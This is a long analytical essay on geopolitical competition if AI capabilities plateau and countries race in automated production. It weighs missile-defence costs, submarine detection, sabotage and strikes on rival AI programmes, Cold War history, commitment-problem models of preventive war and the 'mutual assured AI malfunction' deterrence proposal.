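In January 2025 President Trump ordered a defence against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. The Congressional Budget Office's *Potential Costs of a National Missile Defense System* (2026) estimates that a system broadly matching that order would cost $1.2 trillion over 20 years. TWZ's *7,800 Interceptors In Space At Core Of $1.2 Trillion Golden Dome Cost* quotes the report's details on the space layer, which would need 7,800 satellites to keep about 20 in position, enough for two shots at each of ten missiles. Each satellite would cost $22 million and last five years. Russia or China could overwhelm the system with the missiles they already have.

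At those prices, the 780 satellites needed for each extra missile would cost about $17 billion. The American Physical Society puts the cost of a new long-range missile at about $20 million, so the satellites would cost roughly 860 times as much as the missile. The Society estimates a ratio of 1,000 to 1, although the costs it lists imply a ratio between 500 to 1 and 900 to 1.

The Pentagon's programme, called Golden Dome, is much smaller than the order suggested. In September 2026 the general in charge said it would prioritise defence against attacks by "rogue" states and surprise attacks on the country's leaders, according to the Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026). The first stage, due in 2028, would connect existing defences, and the second, due in 2035, would add new technology. The official price is $185 billion over ten years.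 Twelve companies have passed ground tests of parts for orbiting interceptors, and flight tests will begin in 2027. The general has told Congress that these interceptors won't go into production unless they are affordable, according to Defense One (2026).

The Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, is more optimistic, arguing that cheaper launches, better manufacturing and AI have made a layered defence "achievable today". Launch accounts for less than 5 per cent of the space layer's estimated cost, so making it cheaper can't help much. An automated economy would have its advantage in manufacturing, where lower costs could matter a great deal.

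### Could cheap engineering change the ratio?

Pimpale expects AI to cut the cost of developing and making military hardware about tenfold by the mid-2030s, without superintelligence or better robots. Much of the price of a rocket or satellite goes to engineers, lawyers and managers. An instrument that helps determine a satellite's orientation can cost over $100,000, although its parts may cost only a few thousand. The price is high because makers spread the cost of design and testing over few sales. With cheap AI engineers, a leader could afford tens of thousands of orbiting interceptors, along with radar satellites and undersea drones to find the follower's weapons before launch.

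A tenfold cut would not be enough in Pimpale's example. It would bring the $10 million interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Reaching the winning price of $100,000 requires a hundredfold cut. The evidence for even a tenfold cut is incomplete. At two American rocket companies, research and administration make up between half and two-thirds of spending. If AI did all of that work for free, total costs would fall by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold cut, production costs would also have to fall to between a fifth and a third of their current level. This is possible, because some production costs are also for office work and suppliers' prices include their own engineers' pay, but robots would make it much easier.

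A more serious problem is that Pimpale assumes the follower's costs stay the same because its AI is worse. At a plateau, the follower's AI engineers are as good as the leader's. If the follower's missiles and the leader's interceptors both become ten times cheaper, their cost ratio doesn't change.

The leader would keep some cost advantage because it produces more. The hardware studies that Davidson and Hadshar collected suggest that quadrupling cumulative production lowers unit costs to between a quarter and a little over half of their previous level. Pimpale's original ratio of 10 to 1 would then fall to between 2.5 to 1 and 6 to 1. A leader with four times the follower's output might manage that, but only if the follower had no decoys.

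With a much larger lead in output, the leader could probably build a defence against the follower's current arsenal, but the follower could add missiles for far less than the leader would have to spend to counter them. Suppose the follower had 300 missiles that it could launch together, and the number of satellites needed rose in proportion to the official American estimate. The leader would need 234,000 satellites, which would cost $5.1 trillion to build and another $1 trillion a year to replace. That is far more than the United States could afford today. After a decade of automated growth, the American economy might be sixteen times larger, and building the satellites would then take about 1 per cent of a year's output. But the follower could add another 300 missiles for about $6 billion, and the leader would have to spend another $5 trillion. Some of the new missiles could even be empty,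 since the satellites can't detect whether a rising missile carries a warhead.

### Can numbers make the ocean transparent?

Quantity may help most in hunting submarines. Radar satellites can sometimes detect the wake that a moving submarine leaves on the surface, and Pimpale adds that lasers in orbit could find submarines as deep as 200 metres in clear weather. Neither method can follow a submarine continuously, so the leader would also need underwater drones.

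If each drone could detect a submarine 10 kilometres away, it would cover about 314 square kilometres, and a little over a million drones would cover the world's oceans. At $1 million each, they would cost more than a trillion dollars, which a much larger automated economy could afford. If the range were only 2 kilometres, the leader would need about 29 million drones. The shorter range may be more realistic, because submarines keep getting quieter while shipping makes the sea noisier.

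Winter-Levy and Lalwani doubt that underwater drones could track missile submarines well enough to disarm a nuclear power. Most of these drones can't stay at sea for long or communicate far without giving themselves away. Decoys can play recordings of a submarine's sound. Russia and China mostly keep their missile submarines close to home, where their navies could find and destroy the drones. The United States tracked Soviet submarines well for part of the Cold War, because they were noisy and had to pass through narrow gaps to reach the Atlantic, but it never tracked them well enough to disarm the Soviet Union.

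New science could make detection easier even at a plateau. *AI and International Security*, an OpenAI paper (Pruet, Makanju et al., 2026), describes a hypothetical scenario in which AI speeds up research on undersea sensing tenfold from 2030. By 2040, detection in this scenario reaches a level that military planners don't expect within the lifetime of America's next missile submarines. A follower with equally good researchers would also find quieter designs and better decoys, but a leader with ten times the laboratories might improve detection first.

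### What numbers can't buy

A rich leader can buy enough interceptors to make up for misses that happen by chance. If each interceptor has an 80 per cent chance of hitting, firing one at each of 100 warheads lets 20 through on average. Firing three at each lets 0.8 through on average, and firing six at each gives a better than 99 per cent chance that none gets through.

Industrial scale can't protect the leader against a mistake that affects every interceptor at once. Suppose the follower has 100 warheads and a 5 per cent chance of having a decoy that fools every interceptor. The leader could fire sixty interceptors at each warhead and still face a 5 per cent chance that all 100 warheads arrive. The same problem arises if the leader doesn't know about a submarine, a base or a route for sending launch orders.

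Winter-Levy and Lalwani's main objection is that an attacker could not be sure a disarming strike would work. It could not rehearse the strike against real submarines on patrol, or test an attack on a real nuclear command network without appearing to start a war. Simulations would include only what the attacker already knew about its enemy. Lalwani asks whether a president would believe an AI system that claimed to know the location of every Chinese nuclear weapon. Even if the attacker were 95 per cent sure of each of four things (preventing a launch before its weapons arrived, finding the submarines, finding the mobile launchers and destroying the silos), it would have only an 81 per cent chance of achieving all four, assuming the risks were independent.

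This argument seems stronger to me than the argument from cost, because it doesn't depend on how large the leader's economy becomes. Its weakness is that governments sometimes go to war when they are far from certain of the outcome. A leader convinced that its rival was about to build something catastrophic might accept a 5 per cent risk, especially if its defences could limit the damage.

### How a follower could reply

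Many of the follower's responses are cheap and need no advanced technology. It can build dummy launchers, cover roads with netting so that satellites can't see which vehicles pass underneath, and drive its real launchers faster and more often. It can dig more silos than it has missiles and move the missiles between them. Pimpale argues that building up an arsenal only helps for a while, because a leader with better AI could pay less to destroy a silo than the follower paid to build it. If the follower's AI is just as good, the leader's cost advantage would have to come from mass production alone.

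Faster-burning missiles would do more to weaken a space-based defence. If the engines burned for 100 seconds instead of 190, an interceptor would have 70 seconds to reach its target instead of 160, and the leader would need about five times as many satellites. Each missile would probably carry a smaller payload, but the follower wouldn't need any more missiles.

The follower could also attack the satellites. Stein and colleagues cite a 1990 American study which found that small ground-launched weapons could destroy undefended orbiting interceptors at a cost advantage of about 40 to 1. The anti-satellite weapons Russia and China have tested probably cost much more. The follower would need only to open a gap above its launch sites, where about 20 interceptors are in position at a time in the official American design. Others would drift into the gap within roughly 200 seconds, so the follower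 would have to launch its missiles almost immediately, which would be hard for a country that had just suffered a nuclear attack.

The follower could protect its silo-based missiles by launching on warning, which means firing them when its sensors detect an attack, so that the leader's weapons hit empty silos. The leader could try to leave it no time to react by firing missiles from submarines on low paths, which can travel 2,000 kilometres in about ten minutes. Some countries have also arranged to retaliate even if their political leaders are killed. British submarine commanders carry sealed instructions from the prime minister, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could trigger retaliation automatically.

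Even a perfect missile defence would leave other ways to deliver a bomb. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles. A follower could also use low-flying cruise missiles, or hide weapons in the leader's territory in advance, as Ukraine did when it smuggled drones into Russia to attack its airfields. The leader could watch every port, road and stretch of coast if it had enough robots and sensors, but each route would need its own defence.

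### The dangerous years of construction

The American Physical Society notes that a defence against nuclear missiles offers decisive protection only when it is nearly perfect, but affects the arms race immediately. A country building one would therefore frighten its rivals long before it had decisive protection.

Even a small missile defence could be useful to a country that struck first. If a follower has 200 missiles, a system that can stop ten is almost useless against a launch of all of them. But if a surprise attack destroyed 95 per cent of the missiles, the system could stop the ten that were left. A government that wanted protection only from North Korea might build exactly the same system, and the follower couldn't tell which purpose it served by counting satellites.

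The danger in this period depends on whether the leader builds faster than the follower adapts. Winter-Levy points out that rivals would see a leader filling the ocean with sensors or the sky with interceptors, and would have time to respond. They might not notice a sudden improvement in how well the leader's AI interpreted pictures it already had. Rivals would therefore get more warning of an advantage from scale than of one from intelligence. Building and launching 234,000 satellites would take years, and the follower could add missiles throughout.

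The follower's responses would also be dangerous. Keeping missiles ready to launch on warning leaves only minutes to recognise a false alarm. Giving local commanders the authority to fire preserves the ability to retaliate if the capital is lost, but it increases the number of people who can decide to launch. Launchers that drive faster have more accidents. The follower might also consider attacking before the system was finished.

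A treaty could limit interceptors and satellites before that point. Pimpale thinks the leader would have no reason to sign one, because only the follower would benefit. That may be true of a leader close to a working shield. But the leader would also gain from a limit during most of the construction period, when it would be as exposed to attack as ever and its rival would have more missiles and less time to decide whether to use them.

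## Which preventive actions would a production advantage make possible?

A nuclear deterrent protects a country much better against invasion than against an embargo or a computer virus. A leader in production would therefore have ways to slow a nuclear-armed rival's programme, and many more ways to slow that of a rival without nuclear weapons. The table gives rough judgements of the lead each action needs. Those for strikes, ultimatums and occupation apply to a case where the follower has no survivable nuclear deterrent and the leader can use half of its weapons at a distance.

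| Action | Lead in output | How long the effect lasts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Withholding chips, tools or materials | None, if the leader controls a key supply | A few years for gears and magnets, perhaps ten for the best lithography |
| Buying up supplies and factories | About 2 times | Until new mines and factories open |
| Paying for inspection and limits | 4 times or more | As long as both sides keep the bargain |
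| Sabotage | None | Weeks to a year |
| Air and missile strikes | About 6 times | Four months to four years, depending on the target |
| Ultimatum | About 20 times | As long as the follower believes the threat |
| Occupation | 6 times or more, plus millions of robots or troops | Until the occupier leaves |

### Withholding supplies, or buying them

A leader can withhold only what the follower can't make or buy elsewhere, so a large economy is not enough for an embargo, though it helps the leader bear the lost sales for longer. Suppose an embargo lowers the follower's growth rate from 0.6 to 0.4 a year for five years. The follower ends up at little more than a third of the size it would have reached, and a leader that was twice the follower's size is now more than five times its size. If the follower then finds its own supplies and grows as fast as before, the larger gap remains. A temporary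 embargo can therefore have a lasting effect on industry, although it does much less to stop the spread of AI software.

Buying up supplies could work for a short time. A rich leader could, for example, order the world's entire output of precision gearboxes for robot joints, but high prices would soon encourage other companies to make them. Forethought also asks whether the leader's companies could gradually buy most of the world's factories and machines. The companies could then decide what those factories made, but only until a frightened government seized the factories.

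### Paying a rival to accept limits

A leader with four times the follower's output could raise the follower's income by a fifth by giving away 5 per cent of its own. But a follower growing at 0.6 a year would gain as much by itself in under four months, so a fixed payment would not persuade it to stop growing. The leader would have to offer a share of its future growth, or ask the follower to limit only weapons and the most dangerous AI research.

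*International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) proposes using AI hardware to enforce such limits. One kind of guarantee would ensure that AI development didn't significantly change the balance of power among major states. Another would let the balance change but protect each country's sovereignty and nuclear deterrent. A leader would probably accept only the second. If AI had reached a plateau, inspectors would also need to visit factories, because the main danger would be the number of weapons those factories could make.

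The follower would also have to trust the leader. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, explain that this is hard because a penalty that would deter the leader from breaking its word today might be trivial once it was much richer, and because a peaceful government might change its mind or lose office. They suggest "foreclosure guarantees", steps that make it difficult or impossible for the leader to destroy its rival. In a contest of scale, the most obvious step would be to preserve the rival's nuclear deterrent by not building a large missile defence or filling the sea with sensors. Patell and Guest think promises of restraint would be most useful when the rival was unsure of the leader's power and intentions. The promises might need to last only until the rival expected to catch up.

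### Sabotage and strikes

Sabotage takes little industrial strength. A leader with more AI workers could look for weaknesses in more places, but if AI capabilities had plateaued, the follower's AI defenders would be just as skilled. *AI Sovereignty* (2026) predicts that military planners will treat data centres as targets, as they did airfields and missile silos in the Cold War. It also mentions cyberattacks, interference with suppliers, and propaganda that encourages local opposition to data centres and the power and water projects they need.

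The effects of sabotage may not last. In February 1943 Norwegian saboteurs wrecked a plant that made heavy water for Germany's nuclear research, but the Germans had it working again within months. The supply ended only after an American bombing raid that November and the sinking of a ferry in early 1944. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) warns that AI projects might eventually become so secure that only missiles could stop them.

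Scale matters more for missile strikes, since the leader can hit many targets and replace the missiles it uses. Chip factories look like the best targets because they take years to replace, while robot factories and data centres can take only months. But today's most important chip factories are in Taiwan and supply American companies. Destroying power stations would stop data centres and factories together, but it would also cut power to hospitals and water pumps, and the leader would then lose much of its support abroad.

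Strikes on large data centres would also become less useful over time. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect better algorithms, better chips and methods of training AI across many sites to make such centres unnecessary. In the MacAskill and Moorhouse scenario where algorithms become 2.5 times more efficient each year, the same work would need about a hundredth of the computing power after five years. Under a strict plateau, where algorithms stopped improving, the follower would depend on its large data centres for longer.

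### Could the leader threaten or occupy its rival?

An ultimatum succeeds only if the follower believes that it would lose a war and that it would be safe if it obeyed. A larger lead makes defeat more certain but also gives the follower more to fear once it has disarmed. The follower must also be able to prove that it has obeyed. In 2003 Iraq no longer had a nuclear weapons programme, but it had obstructed inspectors for years, and the United States invaded. The Office of Net Assessment's *Historical Trends on Preemption* (2008), a study for the Pentagon, notes that preventive action can destroy the evidence that a threat existed. The leader should therefore expect other countries to doubt its reasons, even if the threat was real.

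Occupying a rival country would let the leader conduct its own searches. If robots were as capable as soldiers and on duty four times as many hours, 7 to 9 million of them would be enough to occupy China at the usual ratio of troops to residents. At Binder's central prices, the robots and their servers would cost $300 to $400 billion, less than half of what the United States spends on its military in a year. Money would therefore not be the main obstacle, but the occupiers would still have to find researchers among more than a billion people, many of whom would want to hide them.

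The leader would need fewer resources to let the follower govern itself and threaten to invade if it becomes dangerous. The Soviet Union treated Finland this way for decades. Finland remained a democracy but avoided any policy that might look like a military threat. The Soviet government could easily see whether Finland was joining an alliance or building up its army, but a leader would find it much harder to check whether a follower was obeying a ban on AI research.

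### Why the United States did not stop the Soviet bomb

After the Second World War, the United States had a huge lead in production and the only atomic bombs. The historian Paul Kennedy estimates that it did more than half of the world's manufacturing in 1945. Even in 1953, after other countries had begun to recover, the economic historian Paul Bairoch put the American share at about 45 per cent and the Soviet share at about 11 per cent. A two-year head start would give the same four-to-one ratio if output doubled every year.

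*Historical Trends on Preemption* describes several of the milder options that the United States tried. President Truman refused to share the secret of the bomb. The United States also tried to buy up the world's known uranium, but the Soviet Union found enough in its own territory and in Czechoslovakia. The 1946 Baruch Plan proposed destroying all atomic weapons and putting all nuclear industry under United Nations control. Stalin, who had started his own bomb project in 1943, turned it down. Foreign managers might have weakened his control of the country. Also, if the agreement had later collapsed, only the United States would have known from experience how to make a bomb. A leader in automated production would have a similar advantage if an agreement to limit factories collapsed.

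The United States could have tried to impose the plan by threatening to destroy one Soviet city after another, but it had few weapons ready. It had about 2 bombs at the end of 1945, 9 in mid-1946, 13 in mid-1947 and 50 in mid-1948, when only about 30 aircraft could carry them. American planners also knew so little about Soviet territory that they relied partly on wartime German photographs. In May 1949 a committee of senior officers concluded that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would not defeat the Soviet Union. American troops could not have compensated for the limits of the bombing, since the army had shrunk from more than eight million men to fewer than two million in nine months, according to American Foreign Relations' *Nuclear Strategy and Diplomacy*.

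The Office of Net Assessment study considers these explanations incomplete, because a government with so much industry could have built more bombs and kept a larger army. Many American scientists expected the Soviet bomb to take about ten years rather than four, so the matter seemed less urgent. The diplomat George Kennan argued that the Soviet Union was more patient than Nazi Germany and would weaken if the West stopped it from expanding. The study gives most weight to a moral objection, that Americans did not think of themselves as people who started wars. It finds only a few open supporters of preventive war, including General Leslie Groves, who had run the atomic bomb project, and John von Neumann.

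Other historians find that preventive war attracted more interest. Gentile writes that the idea became widespread and influenced military planning, although leaders spoke of it cryptically. Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, discuss Marc Trachtenberg's conclusion that the impulse towards preventive war was much stronger during the Cold War than many scholars had realised. Trachtenberg admitted that the evidence had changed his own mind. In an earlier article, he argued that the United States was cautious around 1950 largely because its forces were too weak for a confrontation, and that its policy became bolder as it rearmed.

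Part of this disagreement is about dates. Much of Trachtenberg's evidence comes from after the Soviet test of August 1949 had ended the monopoly. The public argument was loudest in this later period, when the safest time to act had passed. Time's *Background For War* (1950) reports that the Secretary of the Navy publicly suggested a "war of aggression for peace". The air force suspended Major General Orvil Anderson for saying that he could destroy the Soviet atomic sites within a week.

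The philosopher Bertrand Russell raised the possibility of an ultimatum while the monopoly lasted. Perkins, in *Bertrand Russell and Preventive War*, concludes that Russell publicly supported a form of preventive war. *Did Russell Advocate Preventive Atomic War Against the USSR?* replies that Russell wanted to threaten war in order to prevent it. The distinction matters for judging Russell, but it matters less for a government, because a government that threatens war must decide what to do if the other side refuses.

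The American case shows that a country can have a fourfold lead in production and a monopoly on the most powerful weapon without starting a preventive war, but a future leading country might not hold back. If Trachtenberg is right about the military balance, a country with plenty of robots and missiles would have less reason for caution. If the moral objection mattered more, a dictatorship might behave differently. Betts, who thinks preventive war is almost always a bad idea, finds Trachtenberg slightly too sympathetic to the case for it.

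### Can a programme stay destroyed?

In a plateau world, the follower would already know how to make human-level AI, whereas the Soviet Union had to learn how to make an atomic bomb. A model with a trillion parameters takes up one or two terabytes, which fits on a drive the size of a phone, so bombing a data centre would destroy the chips but probably not every copy of the model. The follower could start again as soon as it had more chips and electricity.

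AI research would be much easier to hide than an industrial build-up, since millions of robots need power lines, mines and large buildings. By Binder's central estimate, a thousand servers could do the mental work of about 131,000 people and use no more power than many ordinary factories. Pruet and colleagues list as an open question whether AI could make important scientific discoveries inside a data centre that outsiders could hardly observe. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that AI is harder to count than aircraft or missiles.

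The difficulty of enforcement depends on what the leader fears. If it fears an equally large industrial rival, it can watch for new power stations and factories and ignore a few hidden servers. Preventing somebody from breaking through the plateau and building a much smarter AI is harder, because the leader has to find almost every serious research project in the world, including those in friendly countries and at its own companies. A larger economy could pay for more satellites and inspectors, but the inspectors might still not know where to look.

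### One strike or permanent enforcement?

A single strike could have a lasting effect on the balance of industry if growth were fast. Suppose the leader is four times as large as the follower, and a strike stops the follower's growth for three years. If output doubles every year, the leader becomes 32 times as large as the follower. If output doubles every 2.2 years, it becomes only about 10 times as large. In both cases the follower could resume AI research long before its factories had recovered.

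To keep a programme stopped, the leader would have to keep attacking or inspecting it. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey (1945) describes a sustained bombing campaign against Leuna, Germany's largest synthetic fuel plant. The first raid, in May 1944, stopped production completely, but the plant was partly working ten days later and had reached 75 per cent of its capacity by early July. The Allies attacked it 22 times before the war ended and kept its average output to 9 per cent of capacity. The leader's factories could supply the missiles for a campaign like this for many years, but Leuna was a huge plant that couldn't move, and a follower would build its next data centre somewhere harder to find.

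Inspection can work for longer. After Iraq's defeat in 1991, inspectors supervised the destruction of its nuclear programme, and twelve years later it had not rebuilt one. But the governments enforcing the ban weren't sure of that, and the effort ended in a war over a programme that no longer existed. With many countries to watch, inspectors would be more likely to miss something. If each secret attempt to rebuild had a 5 per cent chance of escaping notice, at least one of 14 attempts would probably escape it.

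Delay could still be valuable if somebody used the time to solve the underlying problem. *"Pivotal Acts" means something specific* objects to calling a step a "pivotal act" if it only delays advanced AI by a few years or decades. *Shutting down all competing AI projects might not buy a lot of time* raises a further doubt, that the winners could still face pressure from their own side to move quickly. A leader that had stopped every foreign programme might find that its own companies wanted to resume the same research.

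### The case against acting alone

In *pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, the AI researcher Andrew Critch accepts that humanity may need to change course but argues that no single institution should force it to. If a laboratory plans to destroy everyone else's AI chips, fear will drive other laboratories to race to act first. The laboratory planning the attack must also hire people willing to break property laws and violate borders, and its chief executive might wonder whether one of them would steal a copy of the AI. Critch would prefer several governments and companies to make the change in stages, for example by each building part of a system that shuts down dangerous computers.

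Critch was writing about laboratories, but the argument also applies to a country that leads in production. If the United States attacked foreign AI programmes without its allies' agreement, it could lose some of the foreign suppliers that its lead in chips depends on.

In the comments on Critch's essay, Yudkowsky replied that shared plans sound gentler only because they are vague, since someone would still have to monitor every computer and decide what to do about countries that refused. Another participant said that doing nothing is "safer" in the sense that an actor is less likely to cause a disaster itself, but that it may not reduce the overall chance of one. They expected AI to destroy the world within a few years of its invention unless somebody intervened, and thought it unwise to make people ashamed of discussing forceful options.

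That reply is much weaker if AI has stopped improving. Systems of roughly human ability could still help terrorists or start wars, but governments would have years of experience with them and more time to agree on rules. Yudkowsky's question about countries that refuse would remain. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a useful comparison, because most countries joined it without being attacked. Many thought they would be safer without nuclear weapons as long as their neighbours had none, and the great powers also applied pressure and offered technical help. Yet India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out of the treaty and built their own bombs, and North Korea left it and built them too. A similar record would be enough for a leader that wanted to avoid an equally powerful rival, but not for one that believed a single hidden programme could be catastrophic.

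## Would a rival that is falling behind act first?

A country can see that it is falling behind in factories. On the slower of Binder's timetables, a leader with a two-year head start needs about seven years to become twice the size of a rival that began as its equal. During those years, satellites can photograph the leader's new power stations, and mining companies will notice its orders for copper. A jump in software might leave no such trace. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) discuss the worry that AI research run entirely by AI could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, too fast for rivals to respond. They reply that most projections range from months to years, but even a year is a short time to respond if a government doesn't know the process has begun.

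A visible build-up also lets the follower put off its decision. Pimpale points out that sabotaging a rival's AI works only before the rival has trained a sufficiently capable system, whereas factories remain vulnerable for as long as they stand. Sarah Kreps, writing in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), thinks the main danger is a long period in which states can't tell how far their rivals have got. Power stations are easier to assess than algorithms, so a contest of scale should lead to fewer such misjudgments. But a follower that judges its prospects accurately might decide to fight because of them.

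### The promise a leader cannot make

War destroys things that both sides want, so there should always be a settlement that both prefer. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on LessWrong, gives the example of Strongland, which has an 80 per cent chance of beating Weakville in a war. Both would do better if Weakville gave up about 80 per cent of what they were disputing without a fight.

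James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives two main reasons why sensible governments might still fail to settle a dispute without war. The first is that they bluff about their strength and determination, so neither knows what the other would accept. The second, the commitment problem, can cause war even if neither side has any secrets. A settlement lasts while each side could fight if the other broke it. If one side becomes much stronger, it will want better terms, and no court can hold it to the old ones. Its rival foresees this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

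In this theory, a declining country attacks because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, even if it doesn't expect to be invaded. Fearon's example is the 1991 Gulf War. If Iraq had gone on from Kuwait to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would have had great bargaining power over the price of oil, though it would not have invaded the United States. Likewise, a country that leads in automated production might dictate who could buy chips or put satellites in orbit without ever sending robot soldiers abroad.

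Similar fears influenced Germany in 1914. German leaders saw Russia's army growing and expected the larger army to support a bolder Russian policy in the Balkans, which could break up Germany's ally Austria-Hungary. Russia might have wanted to promise restraint, but nobody would have believed it would keep the promise once it was stronger. Fearon doubts that this fear caused the war by itself. Germany seems to have hoped at first that Russia would back down, and the fear made it more willing to risk that Russia would not.

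A simple formula shows when the follower should fight. Treat everything the two countries dispute, now and in the future, as worth 1. The follower attacks if

p1(1 − d) > (1 − f) + f × p2(1 − d)

Here p1 is the follower's chance of winning now, p2 is its chance after the balance has shifted, d is the share of the value that war destroys, and f is the weight the follower gives to the time after the shift. The left side is what the follower expects from war today, and the right side is the most it can expect from peace. The leader could give it everything until the balance shifts, which is worth 1 − f, but afterwards would offer only what the follower could win by fighting then.

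Suppose the follower's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.1, and f is 0.9. If war would destroy a fifth of the value, fighting now is worth 0.4 and waiting is worth 0.172, so the follower attacks. It waits if war would destroy nine-tenths, because fighting is then worth 0.05 and waiting 0.109. Fighting and waiting are worth the same when war would destroy about 76 per cent of the value. Many conventional wars would destroy less than that, but a large nuclear war would probably destroy more.

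Under the formula, the leader sets the terms after the shift. In *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006), the declining side instead makes the offers and keeps whatever its rival could not gain by fighting. With the same numbers, the follower would then attack only if war destroyed less than about 24 per cent. A follower that still controlled something the leader needed, such as magnets or lithography machines, might be able to bargain this way, and would have less reason to fight than one with nothing to sell.

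### How much does a slow decline help?

Powell's main finding is that large, rapid shifts of power can lead to war because the side that will become stronger can't compensate its rival enough beforehand. A slow shift is easier to compensate for, and applying the formula one year at a time shows how much easier. In the table, the follower starts with an even chance of winning, and each entry is the share of the disputed value that war must destroy before waiting becomes the better choice. The columns show how much less the follower values each year than the year before.

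| Change in its chance of winning | 5 per cent less | 2 per cent less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Falls from 50 to 10 per cent in one year | 88 per cent | 95 per cent |
| Falls from 50 to 30 per cent in one year | 77 per cent | 90 per cent |
| Falls by 4 points a year for ten years | 21 per cent | 59 per cent |

The first and last rows end at the same place, but a follower that loses ground suddenly should attack even if war would destroy most of what it wants, while a much less destructive war is enough to deter one that loses ground evenly over ten years. The follower is also most tempted to attack at the beginning. By the time its chance of winning has fallen to 30 per cent, the follower in the first column would fight only if war destroyed less than about 6 per cent of what it wants.

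An industrial build-up would probably not shift power so evenly. In the earlier example of two countries with large existing arsenals, the leader's advantage in weapons was only 1.2 to 1 when the follower began to automate, and 2.5 to 1 three years later. A follower could feel safe for most of a decade and then lose much of its chance of winning in two or three years. The table also assumes that the leader would give up everything in dispute for a year to keep the peace, which no government is likely to do. Real followers would therefore be more tempted to act first than these numbers suggest.

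Another weakness of the theory, which Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) raise in *The Armed Peace*, is that it doesn't explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. The formula assumes that one side wins everything for ever, but a real attack on the leader's factories would leave the leader with its designs, its engineers and a strong desire for revenge. Unless the follower could occupy the leader's territory or change its government, the same problem would return as soon as the leader rebuilt, which makes attack look less attractive.

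### Could the follower destroy the lead?

Factories, chip plants and power stations are easy to find, but there are many of them. If the leader's output doubles every year, it needs about four months to recover from an attack that destroys a fifth of its industry, and a year to recover from one that destroys half. With a doubling time of 1.7 years, recovery would take about seven months and 1.7 years, respectively. These figures assume that the damaged economy grows as fast as before. If the leader lost half of its industry and replied by destroying half of the follower's, both countries would be poorer, but the ratio between their industrial capacities would be unchanged.

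The follower would do better to attack things that take unusually long to replace, such as advanced chip plants. The electricity grid may be another good target, because large transformers can take years to replace. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes how hackers could switch large numbers of digital thermostats on and off together, causing power surges that burn out transformers. But a leader with plenty of robots could make spare transformers in advance, and would have years to do so.

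The number of targets also grows with the leader's economy. A follower that would need to hit 1,000 sites today might need to hit 8,000 after that economy has doubled three times, and the leader would have more defences by then. A slow build-up gives the follower time to decide whether to act, but its ability to do serious damage declines as it waits.

### Deterrence by mutual sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks and colleagues propose using the threat of this kind of attack to keep the peace. They call the scheme Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Any state that tried to dominate the world through AI would expect its rivals to disable the project before it succeeded. The rivals could start with spying, then secretly spoil training runs, then openly attack data centres or power plants with computer viruses, and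 bomb them only if all this failed.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this situation already exists, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building them underground could take three to five times as long and cost hundreds of billions of dollars, and spies and hackers could still get in. They mainly propose ways to keep the threat from turning into a wider war. States would explain in advance what they would do at each stage, build data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them. The United States and the Soviet Union similarly agreed in 1972 to limit missile defences so that both would stay vulnerable.

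In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, an early criticism published by RAND, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) argued that a threat of sabotage might not stop a determined rival, because giving up the programme would be about as bad for it as losing the programme to an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the threat would still be useful because it could push the rival towards less dangerous methods and force it to spend money on protection. This is a reasonable defence of a modest version of the scheme, but in making it they concede that the rival may carry on.

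Other critics doubt that anyone would know when to attack. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, by a co-author of the RAND criticism, says there is no obvious threshold, and that a country able to reach superintelligence quickly could escape the threat. *Refining MAIM*, from MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligence, identifies the underlying assumption that outsiders can detect dangerous progress and interrupt it in time. Peter Wildeford disputes the nuclear comparison in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and he and Oscar Delaney have argued that sabotage is less reliable than nuclear retaliation and harder to trace. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that sabotage doesn't have to be traceable, because its purpose is to stop a project, not to punish an attack.

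If AI has reached a plateau, the objection about speed mostly disappears, since no country can build thousands of factories in a week. But the threshold for acting becomes harder to set. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest acting when a rival lets AI systems design their own successors without human help. An industrial contest has no such distinctive event, because the leader expands gradually, one power station after another. The scheme also recommends sparing ordinary data centres, but the follower cannot do so here, because the servers that answer customers' questions could control robots the next day. Mutual sabotage therefore seems better suited to a race for superintelligence than to a race in production, even though production is easier to see.

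### Is the leader more likely to attack?

The leading country can also start a preventive war. In *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a working paper, RAND researchers Burdette and Demelash (2025) consider three scenarios and conclude that war is unlikely in absolute terms. They think a country is more likely to attack to preserve its monopoly on human-level AI than to prevent another country from getting one.

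RAND's later report, quoted in the newsletter Import AI, describes the conditions that would make an attack most likely. Leaders would have to believe that advanced AI brings explosive growth and decisive military advantages, and the risk would be greater still if they expected rapid changes and a lasting benefit from being first. A successful industrial explosion would clearly meet the growth condition. Meeting the others would depend on how fast output doubled and how easily the follower could copy the leader's methods. If output doubled every two years and copying were quick, RAND's reasoning would give little cause to expect an attack by either side.

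In a chapter of the 2025 collection, Fearon argues that even massive economic growth gives a country little ability to conquer a nuclear-armed rival, so the rival has less reason to attack to prevent that growth. In the formula, the rival's later chance of defending what it cares about most stays high. This holds only while the rival trusts its deterrent. In another chapter, Karl Mueller stresses that leaders act on what they believe, and a false belief that the other side is about to build a perfect missile shield could be as dangerous as a true one.

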